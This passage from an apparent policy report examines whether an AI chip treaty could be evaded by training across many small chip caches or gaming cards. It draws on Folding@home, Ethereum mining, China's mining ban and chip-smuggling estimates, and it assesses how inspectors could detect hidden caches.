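Splitting a model becomes easier in one way as the model grows. If developers double the width of its layers, the traffic between stages doubles but the computation within each stage quadruples, so the links have more time to send each byte. But if the larger model also needs more stages, each piece of text passes through a longer chain of machines, and a shortage of machines at any stage delays the rest. Avraham and colleagues do not claim that every part of their system would work at larger scale, and Pluralis-8B has only about a tenth as many weights as would fit in a cache under the memory limit. Pluralis-8B shows that developers could avoid the limit in principle, but not yet that they can train a model too large for one cache this way.

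### Work that needs less communication

Chips do work besides pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Some of that work is much easier to spread across many sites.

| Work | What the sites exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | The full gradient, 144 GB for 72 billion weights | Every step |
| Low-communication pretraining | Compressed updates of about 2 GB each | About every 20 minutes in Covenant-72B |
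| Pretraining with a split model | Compressed intermediate results | Continuously |
| Generating data for reinforcement learning | Text in one direction, new weights in the other | Every few updates |
| Running a finished model | Nothing, if each site has its own copy | Never |

Developers use reinforcement learning, a later phase of training, to improve a model's reasoning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and the developers adjust the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Only the adjustment requires chips that work closely together. Any site with a copy of the model can generate attempts and send them back as text. A thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each come to about 40 MB, which takes a few seconds to send at 100 Mbit/s.

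The sites also need new weights periodically. For a model of 32 billion weights, each update is a 64 GB download, which takes almost an hour and a half at the same speed. The sites can keep working during the download because attempts from a slightly older version are still useful. According to Epoch AI, developers often use versions that are two to five updates old. In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train a model of 32 billion weights in this way. The machines that generated attempts did four times as much computation as those that adjusted the weights, so about 80% of the work needed no fast links. Prime Intellect carried out its next, larger project, INTELLECT-3, at one site, which suggests that a single site is still more convenient for a developer who can get one.

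A treaty would therefore have to state whether the computation used to generate attempts counts towards its training limits. If that computation did not count, an owner could do most of a reinforcement-learning run on scattered caches and report only the remaining fifth.

Running a finished model is even easier, because each cache can work alone. At two bytes per weight, a cache at the draft's memory limit could run a model of up to about 600 billion weights and have some memory left for the text the model is processing. That is more than seven times the size of the largest model the cache could train alone.

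## Consumer graphics cards, volunteer computing and mining

The thousand caches hold data-centre chips, but gamers own millions of graphics cards that can do the same arithmetic more slowly. Scher and colleagues would leave ordinary consumer computers unmonitored. Whether that is safe depends on how many gaming cards somebody could gather and how well the cards could train one model. People have twice used huge numbers of these cards for a single task. In 2020 volunteers lent them to Folding@home, which simulates proteins, and until September 2022 miners used them to earn ether, the Ethereum network's currency.

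### Six gaming cards for one H100

The table compares the H100 with two of NVIDIA's fastest gaming cards, the RTX 4090 from 2022 and the RTX 5090 from 2025. Link speeds include traffic in both directions.

| | H100 SXM | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 165 | 209.5 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 24 GB | 32 GB |
| Memory speed | 3,350 GB/s | 1,008 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s |
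| Fastest link to other chips | 900 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 128 GB/s |
| Cards needed to match 16,000 H100s in speed | 16,000 | 96,000 | 75,500 |

For the RTX 4090, the last row comes from this calculation:

16,000 × 989 ÷ 165 ≈ 96,000 cards

At the launch price of about $1,600, these cards would cost $153 million, less than a third of the price of the H100s, although the buyer would also need computers to put them in. They would draw about 43 megawatts at full power, compared with 11 for the H100s.

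The figure of 165 trillion operations per second applies when the card keeps running totals in 32-bit numbers, which developers usually choose for training to avoid rounding errors. With 16-bit totals the card is twice as fast, and 48,000 cards would be enough. A treaty would have to specify which speed counts. US export rules use the highest speed, which counts an RTX 4090 as a third of an H100 instead of a sixth.

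Memory is a bigger handicap than speed. The 96,000 cards have more memory in total than the H100s, but each RTX 4090 has only 24 GB. At 16 bytes per weight, a single card can train a model of at most 1.5 billion weights. An owner would have to combine 54 cards to hold a model of 80 billion weights, the largest that a legal cache of H100s can train. The cards would then exchange data over links with a fourteenth of the capacity of the H100's, or over the internet if they were in different homes.

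### Where an exemption could draw the line

Negotiators could exempt any chip that its maker designs and sells for games. Buyers and customs officers would find this rule easy to apply. But the exemption would depend on the intended customer, and a company could still fill a data hall with gaming cards. Workshops in China have also sold RTX 4090s with the memory doubled to 48 GB.

An exemption based on speed would cover any chip below a fixed score, whatever its purpose. One threshold in US export rules is a score of 4,800, about 0.3 times that of an H100. If the exemption used that score, an owner of 53,000 chips just below it would have the computing speed of 16,000 H100s, and all of the chips would be exempt.

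Memory type can help inspectors tell data-centre chips from gaming cards, because it is visible and a seller cannot change it with a new label. The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor, while gaming cards use cheaper graphics memory. However, some data-centre products also use graphics memory, including NVIDIA's L40S, which has more than a third of the H100's speed.

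The next table applies these three tests to five NVIDIA chips. The RTX 4090 D is a slower version of the RTX 4090 for the Chinese market, and the H20 is a data-centre chip that NVIDIA slowed down for the same market.

| Chip | Exempt as a gaming product | Exempt by speed (score below 4,800) | Exempt by memory type |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Yes | No | Yes |
| RTX 4090 D | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| L40S | No | No | Yes |
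| H20 | No | Yes | No |
| H100 | No | No | No |

An exemption by number would depend on how many cards an owner holds, not on the type of chip. Under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, an owner could have 95 RTX 4090s if the treaty counted them at their usual training speed, or 47 if it used their highest score. The separate memory limit of 1,280 GB in Article II would allow 53. Very few gamers own even ten cards, so any of these limits would exempt households but still cover a hall full of cards. As with all site limits, owners could avoid it by keeping their cards in many small groups.

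A national ceiling cannot sensibly include gaming cards in homes. Suppose the imaginary state has ten million of them, each a tenth as fast as an H100. Together they equal a million H100s, as much as all the AI chips suppliers have delivered to the state. Just 160,000 of the cards would use up a ceiling of 16,000 H100s. Negotiators would have to leave these cards out of the total and judge separately how dangerous they are.

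### The American rule of October 2023

The US government faced a similar choice when it revised its export controls on AI chips. Its October 2022 rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. NVIDIA responded by designing chips for China with slower links. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test because it believed these chips were almost as useful for training.

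CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed the new rule and more than 100 chips it might affect. The rule looks at a chip's total speed, its speed per square millimetre of silicon, and whether its maker designs or markets it for data centres. CSET thinks officials wanted to lower the speed threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 because Chinese companies might make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. On its own, that change would have covered gaming cards and obsolete data-centre chips, which the department did not want to control. With the other two tests, the department could set a low threshold for modern data-centre chips and keep a high one for gaming cards.

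Controls on gaming cards nevertheless tightened. Exporters needed an expedited licence to send China a card with a score of 4,800 or more, and had to apply at least 25 days before shipping. The RTX 4090 scores about 5,300, so it needed this licence. An exporter could still send a 4090 to a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam without any licence, whereas an H100 for an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia needed a full licence that officials would probably refuse. CSET attributes the lighter treatment to the department's view that gaming cards are hard to use in data centres for large-scale training.

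NVIDIA responded with the RTX 4090 D, which scores just under 4,800. A treaty that exempted chips below a fixed speed would give manufacturers the same incentive to stay just under the threshold, and the threshold would not limit how many such cards they sold.

Exporters have to add up the speed of all the chips on a circuit board, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the threshold by mounting several weak chips together. A treaty could copy this safeguard against splitting. However, exporters do not have to add up speed across boards, so eight gaming cards in one computer count as eight products, each measured against the threshold separately.

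The 2023 rule also uses memory type as a warning sign. A factory that receives a chip design from a customer must investigate if the product will have both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The RTX 4090's processor has about 76 billion transistors but no high-bandwidth memory, so a design like it would not trigger the check.

### A million volunteers in 2020

Folding@home began at Stanford University in 2000. Proteins fold into their working shapes in a fraction of a second, but simulating this on one computer could take thousands of years. Voelz, Pande and Bowman (2023), in *Folding@home*, explain how the project divided the work among volunteers' computers. Folding often means waiting for a rare event, and many short simulations are as likely to capture it as one long simulation with the same total simulated time. If a protein takes ten microseconds to fold on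 average, about one in 1,000 separate ten-nanosecond simulations should show it folding. This works less well for proteins that pass through several intermediate stages, and the researchers later developed statistical methods to piece together their folding from many short runs.

Each volunteer's computer downloads a piece of the simulation, works on it for tens of minutes to a few days, and sends back the result. It contacts the project's servers only at the beginning and the end, according to *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021). If a volunteer switches off their computer, the project can give the same piece to somebody else without making anyone wait.

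In early 2020 the project turned to the virus that causes COVID-19. The number of active devices grew from about 30,000 to more than a million in less than three months. At the peak, about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores were running simulations. Zimmerman and colleagues estimate their combined speed at 1.01 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, five times that of the fastest conventional supercomputer of the time. They call the estimate conservative because they assumed that every device was slower than a card from before 2015. The software's developers could not measure the speed directly and had to guess what hardware was in use, because volunteers were anonymous and switched their machines on and off as they liked.

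The pool was small by 2026 standards. Its peak speed equalled that of about 1,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, a sixteenth of what the thousand caches hold. The comparison is rough because protein simulations use different arithmetic, and Kryś and colleagues warn against applying the project's raw speed to AI. They calculate that graphics cards supplied about 94% of that speed, an average of only 3.4 trillion operations per second per card. An RTX 4090 is nearly 50 times faster. If 280,000 volunteers each lent one today, the cards would equal about 47,000 H100s on paper.

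Publicity brought volunteers to Folding@home, including an appeal to gamers that NVIDIA posted on Twitter on 13 March 2020. SETI@home, a project that searched for radio signals from extraterrestrials, was closing at the same time, and its participants were looking for something else to run. Traffic reached 20 times its usual level and overwhelmed the servers, according to IPS News' *Folding@Home had settled into a low-profile niche. Then came COVID-19*, and the project ran out of simulations to send for a while. Institutions also contributed capacity. WashU Medicine lists CERN and the Spanish football league, which provided a supercomputer that it normally used to find illegal broadcasts of matches.

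Most of the volunteers later left. The project's public counter, which uses a longer time window than the paper and gives higher figures, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in April 2020 but showed about 1% of that by October 2025. Greg Bowman, the project's director, told *Ars Technica* in 2023 that the pandemic had given people motivation and time for new hobbies, and that energy prices had since soared. SETI@home also lost participants. It attracted over a million accounts in its first six months, but Strasser, Tancoigne and colleagues found in *Quantifying online citizen science* (2023) that the number of active participants peaked in 2000, a year after the project began, and declined until it closed.

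A hardware maker can recruit people faster than a research group can. Sony added Folding@home to its PlayStation 3 console in 2007, which brought in 15 million users according to IPS News, and ended the arrangement in 2012. A government with influence over a console or card manufacturer might recruit people this way, although any of the millions of owners could examine the software on their machines.

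### The cards that mined ether

Ethereum's miners assembled far more hardware than Folding@home and kept it running for years, because they were paid. They used their cards to guess answers to a puzzle, and whoever found one first added the next block of transactions to Ethereum's ledger and received new ether. Most miners joined pools that shared the rewards, so even the owner of one card had a steady income.

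Nobody counted the cards, but the network's total guessing speed gives an estimate. Shortly before mining ended it was around 900 trillion guesses per second, and a mid-range gaming card of the time, the RTX 3060 Ti, managed about 60 million:

900 × 10¹² ÷ (60 × 10⁶) = 15 million cards

There would have been 30 million cards if all had been older ones with half that speed, or about nine million if all had been high-end. Purpose-built mining machines did some of the work, so these figures overstate the number of gaming cards.

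The Ethereum network issued about 13,000 ether a day, worth roughly $20 million at September 2022 prices. Divided among 15 million cards, that is about $1.40 per card per day, before electricity. That was enough to keep millions of cards running in garages and warehouses around the world. Companies trying to organise AI training over the internet have had much less money to offer. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the best-known ones had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, enough to pay Ethereum's miners for a week.

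Cost alone would not prevent a government from renting its citizens' cards, though. An RTX 3060 Ti does about 32 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a thirtieth of an H100's speed, so about 490,000 of them would match 16,000 H100s. At $1.40 a day each, the rent would be around $250 million a year, half the purchase price of the H100s.

Each RTX 3060 Ti has 8 GB of memory, enough to train a model with half a billion weights. Many miners connected each card to the computer through a single data lane instead of the usual 16, because mining hardly used the connection. These machines would need new parts before their cards could work closely together on a model.

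On 15 September 2022 Ethereum replaced mining with a system in which people deposit ether for the right to add blocks, so the income from mining it ended that day. Miners could move to smaller currencies, such as Ethereum Classic, but these paid far too little in total to support all the cards, and many owners switched them off or sold them to gamers. Folding@home's output rose that September and fell again the following February and April. A user of the project's forum speculated that former miners might be lending their cards temporarily.

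A few mining companies moved into AI. CoreWeave, which started out mining ether, became a large cloud provider for AI developers, but it built that business on data-centre chips. Miners lost their main source of income from millions of gaming cards just before the AI boom, yet nobody is known to have gathered those cards for a large training run. The memory and link problems probably explain much of this. The low price of the cards' computing speed evidently did not outweigh these problems for commercial developers, who could legally buy better chips, but a state under a chip treaty would have fewer alternatives.

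### Mining in China after the ban

If governments restricted gaming cards, they would have to suppress computing in millions of private buildings. China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is the best test of how well this works. In May 2021 the central government ordered a crackdown, and in September it declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal and banned new mining projects.

The best estimates concern bitcoin, which miners produce with specialised machines instead of graphics cards. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put China's share of the world's bitcoin mining at about 44% in May 2021, zero in July and 22% in September. The centre relies on the internet addresses that mining pools record, which miners can disguise, so some miners had probably kept working in China through the summer while appearing to be elsewhere. In late 2025 the data service Hashrate Index estimated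 China's share at about 14%. The network's total mining power had grown roughly sixfold since the ban, so China had more mining power than before the ban, although much of the increase came from faster machines.

The ban broke up the largest mining farms within weeks, and many of their owners shipped the machines to the United States and Kazakhstan. But smaller or better-hidden operations returned once mining paid well enough. These should have been fairly easy to find and shut down. A bitcoin machine is loud, runs day and night and draws about 3 kilowatts, several times as much as a gaming card. The Chinese government also has more control over electricity companies and internet providers than most governments do.

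The miners had a motive that participants in a secret AI project would lack, because the bitcoin network pays anyone who takes part, wherever they are. Owners of gaming cards would have no such reason to defy a ban on training unless somebody paid them, but they would have a strong reason to defy a ban on the cards, because they want to play games. China's experience with the miners therefore supports leaving household cards alone. It also suggests that a state that discovered a dispersed network could not promise other governments to shut it down quickly.

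### What gaming cards can train

Protein simulations and mining suited scattered cards because no card needed another card's results. Training is different because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. If 1,000 cards each take one step from the same starting point, averaging their results gives one better-informed step, not 1,000 successive steps. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo only reduce how often cards exchange results. INTELLECT-1 participants exchanged updates every 38 minutes, according to Kryś and colleagues, which is about as often as the quickest Folding@home machines contacted their servers. But every INTELLECT-1 participant needed the combined result of all the others before continuing.

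Most public training runs over the internet, including INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, have also used better hardware than gaming cards. Kryś and colleagues expect that consumer cards may contribute in future and call for an estimate of how much computing power these cards could supply.

The number of cards in each place limits the size of the model it can hold. A home with a single RTX 4090 can hold only 1.5 billion weights. Using 10²⁴ FLOP on a model that small would take about 110 trillion tokens of text, more than seven times the 15 trillion that Meta used for its Llama 3 models. For a run of this size, the homes would have to share a larger model. Pluralis-8B shows that this can work with modest memory. Its 8.6 billion weights were divided into seven stages, and at 16 bytes per weight each stage takes about 20 GB, which would just fit on an RTX 4090. A model of 80 billion weights would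 need more than 50 stages, so every piece of text would have to pass through more than 50 homes and back.

A computer with eight RTX 4090s is much more useful. It has 192 GB of memory, enough to train a model of up to 12 billion weights without splitting the model with another site. Training such a model with 10²⁴ FLOP takes 14 trillion tokens, slightly less than Meta used. The eight cards together are as fast as 1.3 H100s, so the computer is far below a site limit of 16.

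Suppose a government puts 1,000 of these computers in 1,000 offices. The 8,000 cards would cost about $13 million at launch prices and equal 1,335 H100s. Epoch AI's figures suggest a pooling efficiency of 26% for 1,000 groups, so the cards would do the work of about 350 H100s at a single site. At 50% of their top 16-bit speed, they could match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten weeks. The 8-bit arithmetic assumed for the thousand caches would halve that time. But 50% is optimistic given the cards' slow links, and at 25% the 16-bit run would take about 19 weeks. The pooling efficiency could also be much lower, because nobody has trained a model with so many groups. Since the government would own the cards, it would need neither volunteers nor publicity, so the history of Folding@home gives no reassurance about this case.

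Reinforcement learning would suit gaming cards better still. Generating attempts at problems took about 80% of the computation in INTELLECT-2, and gaming cards can do this work. A finished model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 GB, so three or four RTX 4090s in one computer can run it. The computers could work independently of each other, as those of Folding@home's volunteers do. A state could reserve its few undeclared data-centre chips for adjusting the weights and use gaming cards to generate the attempts.

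Exempting every gaming card, regardless of location or how many are kept together, would therefore create a serious loophole. Exempting one or two cards per household would carry much less risk, because few developers could make good use of hardware spread out in such small groups. Owners of larger groups could follow the same rules as owners of other small holdings, and sellers could report bulk orders. The limit would have to change as cards improve. With 96 GB of memory each, four times as much as an RTX 4090 has, two cards could train the same 12-billion-weight model that now takes eight.

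## Can small caches be found?

If low-communication training works with hundreds of groups, the thousand caches in the imaginary state could finish a prohibited run within weeks. The government would also have to keep them secret from foreign intelligence services and from its own people who might talk. How hard that is depends largely on the size of each cache, because some of the best methods for finding large data centres would not detect two servers in a back room.

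### What each method can see

An appendix to the draft agreement rates eleven ways of locating chips, for clusters ranging from one H100-equivalent to 100,000. It gives separate ratings for a government searching its own country and for outsiders checking that government's work. The table shows how eight of the methods rate for outsiders. "Some" means that a method helps but inspectors could not rely on it.

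| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Very useful | Some | None | None |
| Power monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | None | None | None |
| Sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Some |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
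| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Black-market monitoring | None | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Location tracking by chip firmware | None | None | None | Some | Some |

These ratings are the drafters' judgements. The drafters ran no tests and give no detection rates, so "very useful" could mean a 90% or a 20% chance of finding a cluster.

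Some of the ratings are also hard to reconcile. The drafters consider sales records very useful to outsiders at 16 chips but only somewhat useful to the government, although the government would have complete records and outsiders might see only samples. They also rate whistleblowers higher for outsiders than for governments, which makes more sense because a whistleblower can tell foreign inspectors what the government is hiding.

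Power use shows why the physical methods fail at small sizes. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server. A site with 10,000 chips would draw 13 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. That is probably too low, but inspectors could still visit them all, along with smelters and other heavy users of electricity.

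A cache of 100 chips draws only 130 kilowatts. By the same estimate, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 100 kilowatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores and telephone exchanges also use power continuously on a similar scale. A cache of 16 chips needs only about 21 kilowatts, which could easily go unnoticed on a hospital's electricity bill. Sensors for vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions can help confirm a suspicion about a particular building, but they are not suited to searching a country.

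Large sites are not always visible either. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), a state might be able to completely hide 100,000 running H100-equivalents on the seabed. Satellites would be more likely to detect construction or maintenance, if analysts were watching cable-laying ships and fabrication yards. An underground site would be easier to maintain, and its builders could disguise the work as mining. A state could also hide the power supply, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more electricity than 100,000 H100s need. But hiding a large site in these ways would take many people years of specialised work, far more than putting two servers in an office.

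The remaining ways to find small caches are sales records, undercover work and inspections. The drafters would collect several years of sales records from chip makers, server makers and distributors. They expect even secret government programmes to have bought most of their chips through traceable channels at some point. Undercover officers could also pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips. The drafters rate this as very useful at 100 and 16 chips, but only for a government policing its own country. Inspections would come last because inspectors need an address. Once inside, they would recognise a large data centre, but two AI servers in an office cupboard look much like other office equipment.

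### Six layers, three of them human

Baker and colleagues propose combining six "largely independent" layers of verification, so that a violator who defeats one still has to defeat the others. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors for power use and similar signals. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services.

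The equipment mostly checks what declared chips are doing. A sensor in a declared data centre cannot detect a server in a basement across town. To cover hidden chips, Baker and colleagues would rely on random checks of chips' locations and owners, or on chips and servers that refuse to run unapproved work. Neither helps much with chips already in use, although inspectors might trace some of them retrospectively. In the first years of an agreement, the search for old chips in small caches would therefore depend mainly on the three human layers.

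These layers could easily fail together. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a government might involve only a few carefully chosen people and keep them under surveillance. If nobody in that group talks to inspectors, they probably won't talk to a foreign spy either. So if each layer misses half of all violations, the chance that all three miss the same violation could be close to a half, rather than the one in eight expected if they failed independently.

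It is unclear whether splitting chips between many sites makes leaks more likely. Baker and colleagues think that an extremely decentralised network would probably need many accomplices. That is true if the people at each site know what the machines are for. But a technician who looks after two servers in a hospital may believe that they analyse scans, so even with a thousand caches, the technicians could have nothing to report. Far fewer people could know the whole plan, including the officials who ordered it, the buyers and the engineers who run the training.

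Inspectors could try to reach that group by having employees visit an office the inspectors control. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that the government could not tell who had reported something. This is practical for the few hundred people who build a leading model, but it would be impractical for every technician in the country. Baker and colleagues already doubt that companies with around 100,000 employees could send everyone.

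### Registries and location checks in 2026

A registry of individual chips would give inspectors a list of chips to look for. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US Bureau of Industry and Security require a notification each time a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. It also recommends that chip designers add software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China.

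The bureau is poorly equipped for a task of this size. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. They report that, as of July 2026, the bureau was struggling to carry out even its existing checks because it had a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has asked for $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year, which they think would still not be enough. They would have exporters and independent auditors do much of the work, but there is no system yet for accrediting such auditors.

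Avellar and Grunewald compare three ways to check where a chip is. Inspectors can visit the site, which works well but takes too much labour for routine use. They can direct someone on site to walk through the building with a camera, although the owner might stage the scene or generate the video with AI. Trusted servers can also measure how quickly the chip responds to a signal. The third method is cheap and almost immediate, so they suggest using it first and sending inspectors when a response looks wrong.

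Timing works better for catching smuggling between countries than for finding a cache within one. A signal travels about 200 km through fibre in a millisecond, so a one-millisecond uncertainty in the round-trip time makes the distance uncertain by about 100 km. That may be precise enough to tell whether a chip has left Malaysia, but not to locate it within Kuala Lumpur. Avellar and Grunewald also note that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. The same gap would help a state that keeps its caches switched off until it needs them.

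If every chip had to respond regularly, a missed response would still be informative, because the agency would know which chip to ask about. This is a long way off for older chips. The agreement's drafters say that current chips lack tracking firmware and that owners could refuse the update. They suggest bundling the update with security patches, which might persuade a company to install it but not a government that is hiding chips.

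### Smuggling as a test

The smuggling of AI chips into China shows how many chips can escape a control system in practice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first estimate starts with indictments and press investigations alleging that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents left legitimate supply chains. Analysts reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. They guessed that investigators had detected about a quarter of the total, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The result was about 530,000.

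The second estimate starts with sellers inside China. Journalists had found dozens of them, and the analysts assumed there were between 38 and 150 in 2024. They multiplied the number of sellers by about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller per year, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. This gave about 700,000 chips. The final figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on the first.

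CNAS had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers claimed to have around 100,000 H100s in total, but the researchers considered these claims unreliable. Some smugglers had simply labelled shipments as tea or toys.

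Even the lower end of Epoch AI's range is 18 times a national ceiling of 16,000, and the central figure would fill about 41,000 caches of 16. But smuggled chips would not necessarily go undeclared under a treaty. The smugglers evaded American rules, and selling these chips within China is legal, so their owners might be willing to declare them to a Chinese register. The estimates therefore show how many chips the United States can lose track of, which may be far more than the Chinese government has lost track of.

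They also show which cases investigators tend to find. Two alleged cases account for almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of diverted chips. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but NVIDIA counted servers equivalent to only 86,000 at the company's sites. The smallest case on the list involves a student with six chips. Journalists described many more sellers who moved dozens or hundreds of chips at a time, but could not count most of the chips sold.

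A secret government programme would probably leave fewer traces than this market did. Smugglers have to advertise to find customers, and journalists can pose as buyers, but a ministry filling its own caches would not need to advertise. Its purchases could also be too small to attract attention. One smuggler's order for 2,400 chips was large enough that NVIDIA staff visited to check the installation, but an order for 16 would be unlikely to prompt a visit.

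### The chance of finding at least one

A state with many caches has many chances to be caught. If each cache has the same yearly chance *p* of discovery, and one discovery has no effect on the others, the chance that inspectors find at least one of a thousand in a year is:

**chance of at least one find = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰**

| Yearly chance for each cache | Average finds in a year | At least one find in a year | At least one in five years |
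|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 99.996% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% | 39% |

If inspectors have a 1% chance each year of finding any given cache out of 1,000, they are practically certain to find at least one. At 0.01%, the state would probably avoid detection for five years. Nobody has measured which figure is closer to the truth, and the ratings in the draft agreement are too vague to help. Even at 1%, inspectors would find only about ten caches, or 160 chips, in the first year, and the other 990 caches could keep operating.

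The formula also shows what a state gains by using smaller caches. Suppose it could keep the same 16,000 chips in either 1,000 caches of 16 or 16 halls of 1,000. If each cache had a 0.01% chance of discovery, the halls would be riskier only if each had a chance above about 0.6%, which is 62 times as high. A difference that large is plausible, because satellite images have some value for finding halls of 1,000 and inspections are more reliable at that size, but it is not certain.

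The assumption that discoveries are independent matters more than the exact value of *p*. Suppose inspectors can find the caches only if a ministry official with the complete list defects, and the chance of that is 1% each year. Each cache still has a 1% chance of discovery, and the average is still ten finds a year. But the chance of finding at least one falls from 99.996% to 1%, because inspectors find either all thousand or none. If the ministry instead runs the caches in 100 separate groups of ten, and finding one cache in a group reveals the other nine, the chance of at least one find is 63%.

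Dependence can also work against the state. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat smuggler can reveal earlier shipments. Similarly, the invoice for one cache might lead investigators to a front company that bought fifty others. Such links could make a second cache much easier to find once the first is discovered, though they would not make the first discovery more likely.

### Estimating the total from two lists

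Inspectors who have found some caches can estimate how many they have missed by comparing two lists. Suppose sales records lead to 200 caches and inspections turn up 150, with 30 on both lists. The sales records then cover 30 of the 150 caches that inspectors found, or 20%. If they cover the same share of all caches, the total is:

200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000 caches

Together the lists contain 320 different caches, so about 680 are still hidden. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking some fish in a lake and counting the marked ones in a second catch. Chance alone makes the result uncertain. With 20 caches on both lists, the estimated total would be 1,500, and with 40 it would be 750.

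The method assumes that being on one list does not affect a cache's chance of being on the other. The way inspectors choose sites could easily break this assumption. Suppose the true number is 1,000. If inspectors used the sales records to decide where to go, perhaps 100 of their 150 finds would already be on the sales list, and the estimate would fall to 300. If they avoided addresses on the sales list to save time, the overlap might be only 10, and the estimate would rise to 3,000.

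A more serious problem is that some caches may be out of reach of both methods. Suppose 500 of the thousand are in ordinary offices and 500 are on military bases that inspectors cannot enter, with chips that never appeared in any sales record. If the sales records lead to 200 of the office caches and inspections independently find 150, about 60 will be on both lists. The estimate is then:

200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500 caches

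This is correct for the offices but misses every cache on the bases. A third list, for example from whistleblowers, could help the agency test whether the first two were independent, but it would not reveal caches that none of the three methods could reach, which are likely to be the ones the government has hidden on purpose.

Epoch AI's two smuggling estimates have a similar weakness. Five cases appear in both its list of diverted chips and its list of resales, but for the largest cases nobody knows how many of the same chips the two lists count. The two estimates are close, but this is weaker support than agreement between two fully separate investigations would be. The analysts did not use the overlap to calculate the total, and could not have done so reliably.

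### What one discovery proves

An agreement could deter a state from hiding chips even if inspectors found only a few caches. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for monitoring data centres, takes a rule from cryptography: a party that wants to cheat in secret has no reason to try if the chance of detection multiplied by what it would lose if caught exceeds the expected gain. Inspectors need to detect such a party only once.

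Under a pure per-site rule, a small cache is lawful, so there is no penalty for being caught with one and better detection does not deter the state. Finding a cache is useful only if it leads to evidence that the cache operates together with others.

Under a national ceiling, each cache found adds 16 chips to the total. The 320 caches on the two lists would contain 5,120 chips, enough to prove a breach of a ceiling of 3,200 but not one of 16,000. The government would find this count much harder to dispute than a national chip balance. To show a breach of the higher ceiling, the agency would have to rely on its estimate of 1,000 caches, which comes to exactly 16,000 chips and could be too high or too low.

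Proving a violation by counting discovered chips could also be very slow. If inspectors found 1% of the remaining caches each year, they would need more than 20 years to find the 201 caches of 16 chips that together exceed a ceiling of 3,200, and most of the chips would have worn out by then. The agreement would also need rules for counting chips after their discovery. If the government could declare the chips after each find and have them removed from the undeclared total, it might never exceed the ceiling. The parties could prevent this by continuing to count discovered chips against the state for several years.

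A single undeclared cache could still have an innocent explanation, such as an office manager forgetting to fill in a form. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* raises the same problem for technical faults, which a cheater could use as an excuse. It suggests that the parties agree beforehand on investigative steps that end in a finding of either error or intent. For caches, the first step could be to trace who paid for the chips. Ten caches bought through the same front company would be much harder to attribute to poor administration than ten at unrelated firms.

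## Should a larger economy have a larger allowance?

Lost forms and other clerical errors will leave more gaps in the records of a state with ten million AI chips than in those of a state with ten thousand, even if both governments are honest. Negotiators could therefore let the allowance grow with a state's stock, for example by setting it at 1% of that stock. Or they could set one number for every state, because 16,000 hidden chips can complete the same training run in any country.

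### What 1% amounts to

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Converting these shares into chips requires a world total. Epoch AI's *Changelog* implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, since it describes an error of about 1 million in April 2026 as roughly 5% of the total. Today's stocks are larger, but these figures are good enough for a comparison. The last column of the table assumes perfect pooling and 50% utilisation.

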